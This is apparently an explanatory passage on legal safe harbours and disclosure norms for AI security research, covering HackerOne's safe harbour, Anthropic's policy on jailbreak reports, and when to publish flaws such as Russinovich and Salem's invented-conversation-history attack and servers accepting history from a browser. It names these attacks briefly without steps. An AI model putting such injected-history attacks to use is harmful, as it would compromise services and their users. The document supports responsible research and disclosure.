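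On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for research on AI systems. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. These promises cover only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a shop's chatbot might need permission from both the shop and the model's provider.

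Anthropic promises in its policy not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. Researchers must not attack other people's accounts, keep data they come across or exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The policy's safe harbour is for finding and disclosing vulnerabilities, and jailbreaks are outside the bounty, so it is unclear how far it protects a researcher who reports a jailbreak by email. HackerOne's general advice is to ask about borderline work before doing it.

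In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of company policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Researchers therefore have the least protection at companies that have thought least about AI reports, which probably include many developers of small chatbots. Researchers can reduce their legal risk by using their own accounts and test data. The Storm-2139 defendants, whom Microsoft accuses of using stolen keys, are a poor comparison for researchers who take these precautions.

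### Publishing the details

Publishing the details of a flaw after a repair helps other developers find the same mistake in their own software and lets customers check that the repair works. When AWS fixed its managed service, it gave customers no version number or code changes to inspect, according to trackr.live. They needed their own test to confirm the fix, and they had to know roughly what had gone wrong to design one. AWS had repaired the service for everyone before it published its notice on 4 August, so the notice put none of that service's customers at risk.

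A framework is different because each developer has to install the new version. Google released its fix about three weeks before the CoreBreak findings received wide coverage, but some applications were presumably still running an old version by then. Gao and colleagues found in their study of phone apps that developers can be slow to act even on a private warning. Publishing working requests while many copies remain unpatched would help attackers immediately, but developers mainly need to know which versions are affected, what an attacker must be able to do and how to fix the flaw.

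Withholding details of a flaw gives limited protection, because a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw from its fix. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking its models from generating exploits automatically. In its policy, the company asks researchers not to discuss a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. This protects users during the repair. The policy sets no deadline for the confirmation, but it does refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

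Delaying publication makes less sense when no complete repair is possible. Russinovich and Salem published their work on invented conversation history with the stated aim of encouraging designers to add safeguards, even though Microsoft considered the problem difficult to fix fully in open models. Waiting for a patch would have left developers of hosted services uninformed for no clear benefit. Similarly, developers using Strands have no repaired version to wait for and need to check now whether their own servers accept history from a browser.
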